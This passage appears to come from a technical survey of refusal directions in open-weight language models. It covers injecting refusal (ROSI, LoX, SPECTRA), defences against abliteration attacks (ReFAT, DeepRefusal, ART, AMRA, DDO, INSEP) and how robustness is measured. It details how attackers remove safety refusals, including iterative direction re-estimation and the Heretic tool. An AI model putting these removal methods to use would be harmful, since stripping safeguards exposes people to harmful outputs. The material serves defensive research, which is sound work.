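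A safety margin could explain why early injection works. Suppose the model refuses when an activation exceeds 6 along r, a harmful prompt's activation starts at 7, and fine-tuning lowers it by 1.5. The unedited model ends at 5.5 and answers. If ROSI has already added 1.5, the activation starts at 8.5 and ends at 7, so the model still refuses. The refusal rate before tuning would barely show this margin, because the model refuses the prompt at both 7 and 8.5. But adding 1.5 after tuning would also bring the activation to 7 and restore the refusal. The margin therefore can't explain why late injection did so badly, unless the late vector was poor or the push was too weak.

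The same table contains evidence that late injection can work. When Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI after SafeLoRA, the refusal rate rose from 95.5 to 98.9 percent, and harmful replies fell from about 25 to 6. This gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is better supported than the gain after ordinary LoRA. Presumably, SafeLoRA had preserved more of the original refusal signal, which would have made the vector better.

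The Dolphin models had also lost much of their refusal through fine-tuning, and ROSI restored a good part of it when the team extracted the vector with a safety system prompt in place. So a rank-one update can restore much of a model's refusal after fine-tuning if the vector is suitable. The team could have used the same safety prompt on the Dolly model.

### Amplifying the alignment update before release

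LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, is another way to strengthen a model before others fine-tune it. Perin, Chen and colleagues published it in 2025. It starts from the change that alignment training made to each weight matrix, keeps the largest low-rank part of that change, and adds more of it:

W′ = W_aligned + α · lowrank(W_aligned − W_base).

Suppose alignment added 3 to the top-left entry of a 2×2 matrix and 0.2 to the bottom-right entry, and left the other entries unchanged. The rank-one part of this change contains only the 3, so with α = 0.5, LoX adds another 1.5 to the top-left entry and nothing to the bottom-right.

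Like early ROSI, LoX aims to push the model further into refusal than it needs to be, so that later training has more to undo. ROSI derives its change from activations, whereas LoX uses the difference between the aligned and base models' weights, so LoX needs the base model and can strengthen different directions in each matrix. That difference also contains whatever else the model learned during alignment, such as how to follow instructions, and LoX may amplify some of that too. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite LoX but do not include it in their fine-tuning test, so it is unclear which method protects a model better.

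### Whether fine-tuning erases an edit

LoRA freezes the weights that contain ROSI's edit, so it can counteract the edit only by learning a separate update. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and could in principle reverse the edit itself.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether full fine-tuning undoes two edits to a model, neither of which adds refusal. One edit removes refusal, and the other shortens replies by amplifying a direction for brevity. They used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and trained the edited models in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset and with reinforcement learning, in which a separate model scores the replies.

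They measured how much of each behavioural change survived. For the edit that removed refusal, the surviving share is

(R_original − R_tuned) / (R_original − R_edited),

where R is the refusal rate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit lowered the refusal rate from 96 to 1 percent and supervised fine-tuning brought it back to 51 percent, so the share is 45/95, or 0.47. Across the five models, an average of 31 percent of the effect survived supervised fine-tuning and 98 percent survived reinforcement learning. About 0.1 percent of the supervised examples contained refusals, and the team believes these were enough to bring much of the behaviour back. The two kinds of training used different data, so the results don't show that one method is gentler than the other.

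Fine-tuning left the edit almost intact, restoring at most 0.79 percent of what it had removed from the weights along the refusal direction. This was true even of models that had largely gone back to refusing, so they were evidently refusing through a different mechanism. Checking whether an edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't establish whether the model still behaves as intended.

The brevity edit is closer to added refusal because it strengthens a behaviour, although it uses the sign-reversed projection rather than ROSI's formula. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept all the added brevity, Qwen3 14B kept 29 percent of it and SOLAR 10.7B kept none. Glass and colleagues attribute the loss of steered behaviour to training examples that oppose it. That explanation fits the results for removed refusals better than the brevity results for Qwen and SOLAR, since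 the data contained few examples that directly opposed brevity.

If added refusal behaves similarly, it should last longest when the new data do little to train the model to answer more freely. Harmless answers to questions that sound dangerous, such as medical questions about overdoses, could weaken it. These predictions are inferred from two other behaviours. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

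### Putting refusal back after fine-tuning

A hospital that has already fine-tuned a model would have to repeat the training to add the vector first. Chhabra and colleagues designed SPECTRA for this situation. It injects a refusal direction into a fine-tuned model without further training. They tested it on public medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, and on medical and financial versions of Gemma 2 9B.

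The method starts from the sign-reversed projection and adds a filter. The researchers run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model, collect the outputs of a block, and find the directions along which those outputs are largest. With Π for the projection onto these directions, the edit is

W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW, which gives h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r.

The push along r therefore depends only on the part of the output that lies in the space typical of harmful prompts. Suppose r = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and Π keeps the first two entries and sets the third to zero.

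- A harmful output of (5, 1, 0) passes through the filter unchanged, so r · Πh = 3 and the model gets a push of 3α.
- A harmless output of (0, 1, 5) becomes (0, 1, 0), so r · Πh = 0 and there is no push. Without the filter, it would have been 4α.

The filter is less selective in practice than the example suggests. Π keeps 2,096 of 4,096 directions for the medical and financial Llama models, and 3,096 for the legal one. Many of these directions must be active for both harmful and harmless text, since the two share grammar and vocabulary. Although Π is called "low-rank", it removes less than half the space. The change to each weight matrix does have rank one, as in ROSI, but with a different row vector.

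Chhabra and colleagues chose which vector to inject, and where, using the test described earlier, which applied the plain sign-reversed projection to the medical Llama model. They took one direction from layer 14 of the original chat model and another from layer 13 of the fine-tuned model, then tried each at both layers. Before any edit, GCG succeeded 31 percent of the time.

| Direction injected | GCG success at layer 13 (%) | GCG success at layer 14 (%) |
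|---|---|---|
| Original model's | 4 | 20 |
| Fine-tuned model's | 25 | 27 |
| Difference between the two | 4 | 18 |

The original direction did better than the recomputed one at both layers. Strangely, the difference between the two directions did just as well, and moving the original direction by one layer raised the success rate from 4 to 20 percent. GCG searches for a new attack string against each edited model, so luck in that search may explain some of these gaps.

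Results from layer 13 suggest why the original direction is better. After medical tuning, harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart along every direction the team tried, and the layer wrote about a quarter less along each refusal direction. Almost all of that drop came from earlier layers sending a weaker signal, not from changes to the layer's own weights. The drop was about as large along the original direction as along the fine-tuned model's. But at the last token of the prompt, the filtered push along the original direction was much larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, while along the fine-tuned model's direction it was only slightly larger.

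The researchers therefore used the original direction at the fine-tuned model's layer for their main tests. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after SPECTRA. In a TAP attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The last column covers harmful requests from the model's own field.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | GCG | TAP | Requests in the model's field |
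|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The refusal rate on 1,000 everyday instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. Scores on medical, legal and financial tests changed by at most 3.3 points, though the financial Gemma model lost 5 points on BoolQ. The repair worked less well on the financial Llama model, which gained little protection except against TAP attacks.

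The length of the vector matters when reproducing SPECTRA. Chhabra and colleagues define r as the unnormalised difference in means, and the formula uses r rᵀ, which grows with the square of r's length. An α of 0.01 with a vector of length 10 therefore has the same effect as an α of 1 with a unit vector. In the Gemma models, α was 0.01 for the attention block and zero for the MLP block. If r had length one, the edit would change what one attention block writes along r by about 1 percent at most, which could hardly produce gains this large.

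*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes the damaged model again on a single safety example. It reports full recovery in five aligned models within a few passes over the example, regardless of how many harmful examples the earlier training had used. It attributes this to the low rank of the safety gradient, meaning that the weight changes needed to restore refusal lie along a few directions.

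The form of the gradient shows how this resembles ROSI. When a matrix W turns an input x into an output y, the gradient of the loss for one token is the outer product of two vectors:

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y) xᵀ.

The trained update has rank one, like ROSI's. But training sets both vectors for each matrix by following the gradient that makes a refusal more likely, which ROSI's formula doesn't use. Later training steps can also correct earlier ones, whereas ROSI changes the weights only once.

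Neither method's results contradict the 85.5 percent measured after late injection. Chhabra and colleagues took the direction from the original model, used a different formula and mostly measured resistance to attacks. Their three Llama 2 models already refused all 100 plain requests before the repair, so they did not have the kind of loss on plain requests that ROSI failed to fix. They also compared ROSI with SPECTRA only on refusals of harmless prompts. One-example repair, unlike late ROSI, retrains the model.

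Both count against the broader conclusion that refusal is hard to restore after fine-tuning disrupts it. Together with the Dolphin results, they suggest that late ROSI did poorly because of its vector or its strength. A direct test would inject the original Llama 2 direction into the model after training on Dolly, at the strength used for early injection, and repeat the 550 prompts. If the rate rises to about 98 percent, a developer can repair a tuned model almost as well as protect it in advance. If it stays near 85 percent, something about training from an already edited model must provide the protection.

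## What happens when the direction is removed

Removing the direction requires only the model's weights and two small sets of prompts, so anyone who downloads a model with strengthened refusal can try it. A short calculation shows its effect on ROSI.

### Removal cancels the injection

Suppose a developer applies ROSI, and somebody then projects the same direction s out of every matrix that the developer edited. The result is

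(I − s sᵀ)(W + α s wᵀ) = (I − s sᵀ)W + α (s − s sᵀs) wᵀ = (I − s sᵀ)W.

The second term is zero because s has length one, so sᵀs = 1. The remaining weights are exactly those of the original model with s removed. They don't depend on α, so a stronger injection doesn't help. The constant bias and the sign-reversed projection also add only along s, so they cancel in the same way.

This is derived from the formulas alone. There seems to be no published test of ROSI against direction removal, and the papers discussed below do not compare their own defences with ROSI.

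An attacker has to estimate the direction from the edited model, and the estimate r may differ from s. If their cosine is c, projecting r out of a unit push along s leaves s − cr. The part of this that still lies along s is

s · (s − cr) = 1 − c².

At c = 0.9, a share of 0.19 remains, and at c = 0.99 only 0.02 remains. The model's own refusal signal along s shrinks by the same factor, so removing an inexact estimate of the direction can still eliminate most of that signal.

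ROSI may make the estimate more accurate. If it pushes harmful prompts further along s than harmless ones, as a defender would want, it adds a multiple of s to the difference in means. Suppose s = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the difference at some layer is (0, 5, 0), so c = 0.8. If ROSI adds 5s, the difference becomes (3, 9, 0) and c rises to 0.95. The share that remains after removal then falls from 0.36 to 0.10.

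Defences designed to resist fine-tuning don't solve the problem either. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two such defences on Llama 3.1 8B. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. After the direction was removed, between 73 and 96 percent of harmful prompts succeeded against SEAM on three test sets, compared with 85 to 97 percent for the unprotected model. TAR did better on all three sets, but its HarmBench figure is 33 percent in one table and 77 percent in another. The TAR model also scored 47.4 percent on MMLU, against 68.0 for the unprotected model, so it may have given fewer harmful answers partly because it had become less capable.

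When an attacker tries to remove the refusal direction, the model keeps refusing only if it can refuse without that direction or if the attacker fails to find the one its refusals depend on.

### Spreading refusal over a longer reply

Three months before they introduced ROSI, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues published a defence against removal in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025). They argue that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and formulaic, which concentrates the signal. They therefore fine-tune models on longer refusals with three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. For example, when asked how to fake an email address for a phishing attack, the model first explains what email spoofing is and then declines to help.

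GPT-4o wrote such replies to 4,289 harmful prompts, and the team added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They fine-tuned three models on these 10,000 examples and tested them on the 550 CatQA prompts. Another model judged whether each reply was safe. For each fine-tuned model, the team tried many candidate directions and reported the one whose removal weakened refusal most while leaving at least 70 percent of replies coherent. Each cell shows the percentages before and after removal.

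| Model | Refusal, ordinary version | Refusal, extended version | Coherent replies, extended version | MMLU, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 100.0 → 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 100.0 → 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 100.0 → 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

When the direction was removed, the extended versions lost at most 9.1 points of refusal. Before any attack, they scored 0.6 to 1.3 points lower on MMLU than the ordinary versions and predicted ordinary text slightly less well. Removal then damaged two of them more than it damaged the ordinary versions, but this affects the attacker, who is left with the damaged model. The team's four measures do not include over-refusal.

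It is less clear why the method works. Abu Shairah and colleagues think that extended refusals spread the signal over many dimensions, so that removing one direction leaves the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts well apart. As evidence, they report that removal reduced the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt by 38 percent in the ordinary Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 13 percent in the extended version. But the Llama results don't fit this explanation, because the model with the larger distance refused less. After removal, the distance was 83 in the ordinary Llama, which refused 20.7 percent of harmful prompts, and 61 in the extended version, which refused 92.7 percent.

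Timing could also explain the result. When an ordinary model reaches the end of a harmful prompt, it is about to write "I'm sorry", so its activations there contain the decision to refuse. A model trained on extended refusals first writes a neutral overview and refuses some sentences later, so the difference in means at the end of the prompt may contain little of the refusal signal. Labunets's account, in which the refusal direction reflects the first word of the refusals in the training data, supports this explanation. If timing is the main reason, the defence depends on attackers measuring activations at the end of the prompt.

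### Training a model to refuse without the direction

A model can also be trained to refuse while the direction is missing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They had found that four types of jailbreak all shift activations away from the refusal direction. When they restored the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful prompts, the attacks mostly stopped working.

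ReFAT removes the direction during training as a substitute for real attacks, which would take more compute. For some of the harmful examples, it subtracts the difference in means v from the activations at every layer and trains the model to refuse anyway. In the example with three numbers, this changes the harmful activation from (5, 5, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The harmless activation was (2, 1, 3), so the model can now distinguish the two only by the third entry. Because training changes the direction, ReFAT recomputes v every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The training data also include harmless prompts, whose activations ReFAT leaves unaltered.

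*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method called DeepRefusal. It computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training it removes the direction at random, choosing each layer and each token with probability 0.5, so a given token at a given layer loses the direction a quarter of the time. It also starts some training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to refuse. This protects against prefilling, an attack in which the user writes a compliant opening for the model to continue.

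The table gives attack success rates, in percent, after the direction is removed. Both teams also trained models to refuse in the ordinary way on the same data, and the comparison shows how much the missing direction contributes.

| Method and model | Unprotected | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| ReFAT, Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
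| ReFAT, Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |
| DeepRefusal, Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 0.2 |
| DeepRefusal, Llama 2 7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 36.9 |
| DeepRefusal, Gemma 7B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 0.0 |

In every case, training without the direction helped far more than ordinary refusal training. The two studies' results can't be compared, because the unprotected Llama 3 8B scored 53.3 percent in one and 92.5 percent in the other.

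This kind of training can teach a model to refuse without the direction that was removed, yet leave it partly reliant on another, as happened with Llama 2. No harmful prompt succeeded when Xie and colleagues attacked the protected model with the direction from the original version, but 36.9 percent did when they used a new direction computed from the protected model.

Recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, should reduce this problem, and ReFAT's own results show that this can work. But when Xie and colleagues tried it in Llama 3, attack success after removal rose from 0.2 to 75.8 percent. They report that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. That version also lost nearly all its protection against prefilling, so something else may have gone wrong in training.

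Both methods take fairly little compute. ReFAT adds about half as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning uses, and no backward passes, while DeepRefusal takes about 45 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. MMLU scores changed by less than one point in every model. DeepRefusal lowered scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, by 0.4 to 0.95 points, but ordinary refusal training lowered them almost as much.

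Over-refusal depends on how often training removes the direction. The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B with DeepRefusal, using the same removal probability for layers and tokens.

| Probability | Attack success after removal (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

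Almost all the protection appears between 0.3 and 0.5, and higher values mostly increase over-refusal. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and a similar collection, so they were hard cases.

ReFAT appeared to cause little over-refusal in its developers' tests, where the protected Llama 3 answered 97.6 percent of XSTest prompts. But Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, measured only 60.4 percent in a public ReFAT version of the same model. They confirmed that this version resists ordinary removal, the standard test, with an attack success rate of 4.4 percent. However, Heretic, a public tool that automatically searches for weight edits that remove refusal, raised the rate to 85.3 percent, close to the 88.7 percent for the unprotected model.

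Kuo and colleagues put some of that search into training. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), computes a direction at every layer in each training step, tries removing each one, and picks the layer where removal makes harmful replies most likely. It then changes the weights so that the model with that direction removed finds harmful replies less likely. Writing CE for the loss on a harmful reply, which is high when the reply is unlikely, ART minimises

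−log(CE + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The gradient is proportional to 1/(CE + ε), so it weakens as the harmful reply becomes less likely. This keeps training from damaging the model without limit. A second term keeps acceptable replies likely. ART doesn't train the attacked model to refuse, only to avoid the harmful reply, so it may produce something evasive instead.

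In Gemma 3 1B, ART lowered attack success after removal from 93 to 49 percent, and from 96 to 67 percent when the attacker also used prefilling. The model refused 11 percent of ordinary Alpaca instructions, up from none. In Llama 3.1 8B, ART cut attack success after removal by 34 points but did nothing against harmful fine-tuning. These rates look worse than those for ReFAT and DeepRefusal partly because Kuo and colleagues use a stricter test. They try removal in many ways for each prompt and count the attack as successful if any of them works. They acknowledge that no defence they tested made a model as safe as it was before the attack.

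### Corrupting the attacker's estimate

Other defences leave the refusal mechanism largely alone and try to make the difference in means point somewhere else. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, does this with a weight edit called AMRA. For a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, let the rows of R be the directions along which its outputs for harmful and harmless prompts differ most. The rows of A are random vectors, the aliases. The edit is

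W′ = W + (A − R)ᵀRW.

The matrix now writes along A what it used to write along R. If R = (1, 0, 0) and A = (0, 0.5, 1), the output (4, 2, 1) becomes (0, 4, 5). Later layers are still set up to read the 4 from the first entry, so AMRA also edits the matrices that read from the stream, using a least-squares fit to keep their outputs as close as possible to the original model's. The match is approximate because the second and third entries now mix the alias with what was there before.

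An attacker who computes a new difference in means may find the alias, since harmful and harmless prompts now differ along it. Any protection probably comes from using different aliases in different layers, so that no single direction covers them all. Muhamed and colleagues tested other linear ways to disguise the refusal direction, such as rotating it, and attackers who re-estimated the direction succeeded 68 to 92 percent of the time.

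Truong's own results are mixed. He measured refusal after removing the direction, using a score that is higher when the model favours refusing. AMRA raised this score from 5.7 to 7.8 in Llama 3 8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 in Gemma 2 9B. Arditi and colleagues use a score that gives the log-odds of a reply opening with a typical refusal word. If Truong's score is the same, 5.7 means the unprotected Llama still had a probability above 99 percent of opening with such a word, so removal had hardly affected it. The protected Gemma's score of −1.3 would mean a probability of about 21 percent, which is a large improvement, but the model would still answer most of the time.

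AMRA did little damage to Llama's performance, but it lowered Gemma's score from 56.2 to 33.6 percent on GSM8K and from 74.1 to 69.3 percent on MMLU. Truong attributes Gemma's larger loss to the edit's higher rank, which was four in Gemma and one in Llama.

Muhamed and colleagues' own defence, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), adds a false signal instead of disguising the real one. It takes over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each one reads the activation's component a along the refusal direction and writes a vector along a decoy direction u, at right angles to refusal. The size of that vector is proportional to

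g(a) = βa²σ(βa),

where β is a positive setting and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With β = 1, g is about 0.7 at a = 1 and 15.7 at a = 4, so a refusal signal four times as strong produces a decoy more than 20 times as large. The decoy therefore stays small for most harmless prompts and can dominate the difference in means.

As a simplified example of how this protects refusal, suppose that for harmful prompts an early layer writes a decoy of 20 along u and a later layer writes a refusal signal of 5 along s. Both are zero for harmless prompts.

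- After the later layer, the difference in means is 5 along s and 20 along u. Its cosine with s is 5/√425, or 0.24.
- An attacker who removes each layer's own estimate deletes the decoy as soon as the early layer writes it. At the later layer, removal takes only 0.24², or 6 percent, of the refusal signal and leaves 4.7.
- If the attacker then repeats the measurement on the altered model, the decoy has gone and the new estimate points mostly along s.

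Muhamed and colleagues prove a general limit on how closely the estimate can line up with refusal. For a single direction, the cosine is at most

(refusal part of the remaining difference) / (size of the decoy − size of the remaining difference),

provided that the decoy is the larger of the two. "Remaining" means everything in the difference except the decoy. In the example this gives 5/(20 − 5) = 0.33, a little above the true value of 0.24. The limit applies to one fixed estimate and does not protect against repeated ones. It also limits an angle, not the amount of refusal lost. In the example, the small angle helps because the decoy has already gone when the later layer writes its signal. If both were still present, removing their combined difference would delete the refusal signal too.

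To choose the decoy directions, DDO optimises four goals on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts:

- The model keeps refusing harmful prompts.
- Its output on harmless prompts hardly changes.
- A simulated removal changes its output as little as possible.
- The first word of a reply to a harmful prompt favours refusal.

DDO keeps the original weights fixed during this step, then writes the decoys into the model file. In Llama 3 8B, removal succeeded 85.1 percent of the time without protection. Random decoys at right angles to refusal only lowered that rate to 72.3 percent, while the full optimisation lowered it to 1.8 percent. The full optimisation also cut Heretic's best result in 200 attempts from 88.7 to 18 percent.

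Estimating the direction repeatedly was much more damaging. An attacker who measured it again after each removal, for up to eight rounds, reached a success rate of 65 percent against the version of DDO built for this attack. The best trained defence in the same test did only slightly better, with an attack success rate of 58 percent. DDO can spread its decoys over more directions to resist attacks that remove several at once, but this weakens each decoy. In one test, it raised the success rate of single-direction removal from 10 to 27 percent.

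DDO lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.1 to 66.8 percent and its compliance on XSTest from 94.8 to 91.6 percent. A further edit that removes a direction for over-refusal raised compliance to 99.2 percent, but it also let Heretic succeed slightly more often (22.3 percent). One optimisation run takes about two minutes on an A100. Choosing settings took 30 runs for each model, so a realistic total is about an hour, compared with one to 15 hours for a single run of the trained defences.

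*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) hides the refusal signal at the layer where the attacker measures it. A trained adapter distorts the activations at that layer, and a second adapter at the next layer restores them, so the rest of the model works as before. The attack Heretic searches for the lowest refusal rate it can reach without changing the model's other output much. The adapters raised that rate from 16.25 to 71.75 percent, averaged over four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The method is weakest against attacks that use one direction for the whole model, perhaps because the attacker can take that direction from a layer without an adapter.

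### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to take away the difference that the attacker measures, without putting a false one in its place. For each prompt, let p be the component of its activation along the difference in means. INSEP measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt are at a given layer by

d = (mean p on harmful prompts − mean p on harmless prompts)² / (sum of the two variances of p).

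Suppose two harmful prompts have p = 5 and p = 9, and two harmless ones have p = 0 and p = 4. The means are 7 and 2 and both variances are 4, so d = (7 − 2)²/(4 + 4) = 25/8, or about 3.1. If training moves the means to 5 and 4 without changing the spread, d falls to 1/8. Halving every activation would leave d unchanged, so the model can't lower d just by making its activations smaller.

INSEP trains a LoRA adapter of rank 32 on the attention and MLP output matrices. Its loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

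loss = λ₁ d/d₀ + λ₂ (refusal loss) + λ₃ (answer loss) + λ₄ (prefill loss).

Here d is an average over the layers where the two kinds of prompt are furthest apart, and d₀ is its value before training. The refusal loss preserves the model's original refusals to harmful prompts, and the answer loss preserves its original answers to harmless ones. The prefill loss trains the model to refuse even after a compliant opening. The team leaves out the original model's mistakes so that training doesn't reinforce them.

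At each step, INSEP draws a batch of prompts and selects the harmful and harmless ones that are easiest to tell apart. It then recomputes the difference in means from these prompts and trains the model to reduce d on them. Without this selection, the adapter could lower the average while leaving some groups of prompts well separated, and an attacker could estimate a useful direction from those groups.

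INSEP differs from concept erasure, which prevents any linear classifier from telling two classes apart. Erasing the difference between harmful and harmless prompts would probably erase refusal too, because the later layers would have no information about which prompts to refuse. INSEP reduces the difference only along the direction that the attacker estimates. The refusal and answer losses penalise changes in the model's behaviour, so the model has to keep the information outside that direction.

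The model might still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, even along the same line. For example, if harmful prompts have p = −3 or 3 and harmless ones have p = −1 or 1, both means are zero, so the difference in means has no component along this line and d is zero. But an MLP can still separate the two kinds of prompt by checking whether p is far from zero. Brugere and colleagues have not established whether their models use a code like this, other directions or something else.

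In Qwen2.5 7B, the defence reduced the average harm score after ordinary removal from 0.80 to 0.05 out of 1, and the score after Heretic from 0.85 to 0.17. MMLU scores hardly changed, and the model refused 6.4 percent of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, up from 5.1 percent. INSEP also ranked first in the team's own comparison of seven defences.

In most of these tests, the attackers estimated the direction from prompts that largely overlap with INSEP's training data. The team reports that the defence also holds against an attacker who uses entirely different prompts. They did not test an attacker who optimises the direction against the protected model, and they note that a future attack could look for nonlinear signals like the one in the example above.

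### Combining these defences with ROSI

None of these teams reports adding a vector like ROSI's to a protected model, but the algebra gives some idea of what would happen. If ReFAT or DeepRefusal teaches a model to refuse without s, removing s would still cancel ROSI's injection. The remaining refusal would come entirely from the training, so ROSI would help only against people who use the model without editing it.

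A decoy could protect the injection. In several layers of three models with DDO, the attacker's estimate had a cosine close to zero with the refusal direction. The share of ROSI's push that survives the first round of removal, 1 − c², should then be close to one. An attacker who measures the direction again could still remove the rest. ROSI could also weaken INSEP. If its push is larger for harmful prompts, it separates harmful and harmless prompts along s again, which INSEP trains the model to avoid.

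An attacker with enough data and hardware can fine-tune the model instead. ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, and the tests of DeepRefusal, DDO and INSEP did not include it. *Fool's Gold* (2026) therefore assumes that the attacker will remove refusal, and makes the harmful answers the model then gives false. The paper suggests that such a defence could be combined with DDO.

All the weight edits also work only if the attacker doesn't have the original model. Truong recommends AMRA only for developers who apply it before first releasing the weights. ROSI has the same limit, so a hospital that publishes a strengthened version of Llama 3.1 8B cannot stop anyone from downloading Meta's version and removing refusal from that.

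## How robustness to removal is measured

A defence's apparent robustness to direction removal depends heavily on the attack and on how the experimenters score the replies. For example, the public ReFAT model that Muhamed and colleagues tested withstood ordinary removal but not Heretic. A low attack success rate can mean that the model still refuses, that the attack was weak, or that the model no longer writes usable replies.

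### What a fair attack looks like

In a fair test, the attacker re-estimates the refusal direction on the defended model, because the defence may have moved it. The attacker should also use prompts the defender never saw, since a defence may hide the direction on its training prompts but leave it exposed on other topics. In Brugere and colleagues' test of INSEP on Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who estimated the direction from an unrelated collection of prompts reached a harm score of 0.033 out of 1, compared with 0.489 on the unprotected model.

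Robustness to removal should be judged by the strongest attack that leaves the model coherent, because an attacker needs only one working copy and can discard the failures. INSEP normally trains on activations at the last token of the prompt, and ordinary removal based on that token gave a harm score of 0.039 in Llama 3.2 1B. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose among several tokens, layers and removal methods, the score rose to 0.328. A version of INSEP that covers the last five tokens lowered it to 0.133.

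An attacker can also measure the direction again after each removal, as Muhamed and colleagues did when they tested DDO. In the same test on Llama 3 8B, the attack's highest success rate was 58 percent against RepBend, which reshapes the model's activations through training, 60 percent against ReFAT, and 75 percent against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to divert its activations on harmful prompts. Ordinary removal had succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against each of the three.

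A weak attack can make an unprotected model look robust. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) removed a direction from ten models and found that Qwen3 refused as often as before. But when Muhamed and colleagues attacked Qwen3 8B, the attack's success rate rose from 8.5 to 90.7 percent. The results probably differ because of the attack used. Agnihotri and colleagues say they subtracted each group's average from its activations before looking for the direction of greatest variation. This sets both averages to zero, so the difference in means disappears before the search begins. The same problem casts doubt on their main finding, that a small model kept most of its refusals when its developers had filtered, rewritten and labelled its pretraining data for safety.

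### Why one harm score is not enough

A guard model labels a reply safe whether it is a refusal, an evasion, an answer to a different question or gibberish.

The table compares two invented models that have the same harm score after an attack. The other rows describe their replies to harmless prompts and their general knowledge.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
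| Coherence: share of replies that are well-formed text | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Directness: share of replies that address the question | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Share of harmless prompts not refused | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MMLU score as a share of the original model's | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Model A is a working model that refuses most harmful requests. Model B is broken, and its low harm score may only reflect that. Brugere and colleagues combine the five measures into one number:

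composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU).

Model A scores 0.90 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855, and Model B scores 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.405. Because the formula takes the minimum, a low refusal rate cannot offset gibberish. The formula still involves a value judgement, because it treats a harm score of 0.3 with no over-refusal as equal to 30 percent over-refusal with no harm.

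The same problem occurs in real models. Muhamed and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B model protected by LAT, which trains a model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its activations. Ordinary removal succeeded only 6.8 percent of the time, but the model answered just 20.8 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, even before the attack.

Judges can also disagree about the same model. When Truong applied CAST to Llama 3 8B, the HarmBench attack success rate was zero, yet Llama Guard labelled 83 percent of replies unsafe. The model's MMLU score had fallen from 69.1 to 33.3 percent, so many of the replies being judged may have been incoherent.

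Agnihotri and colleagues compared several judges with two people, who labelled replies from 20 versions of their models to ten prompts and agreed on 195 of the 200 replies. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human counts. A search for stock refusal phrases had a correlation of about 0.75, and GPT-oss, an open model, had a negative one. These correlations compare the total number of refusals for each model version, so a judge's errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

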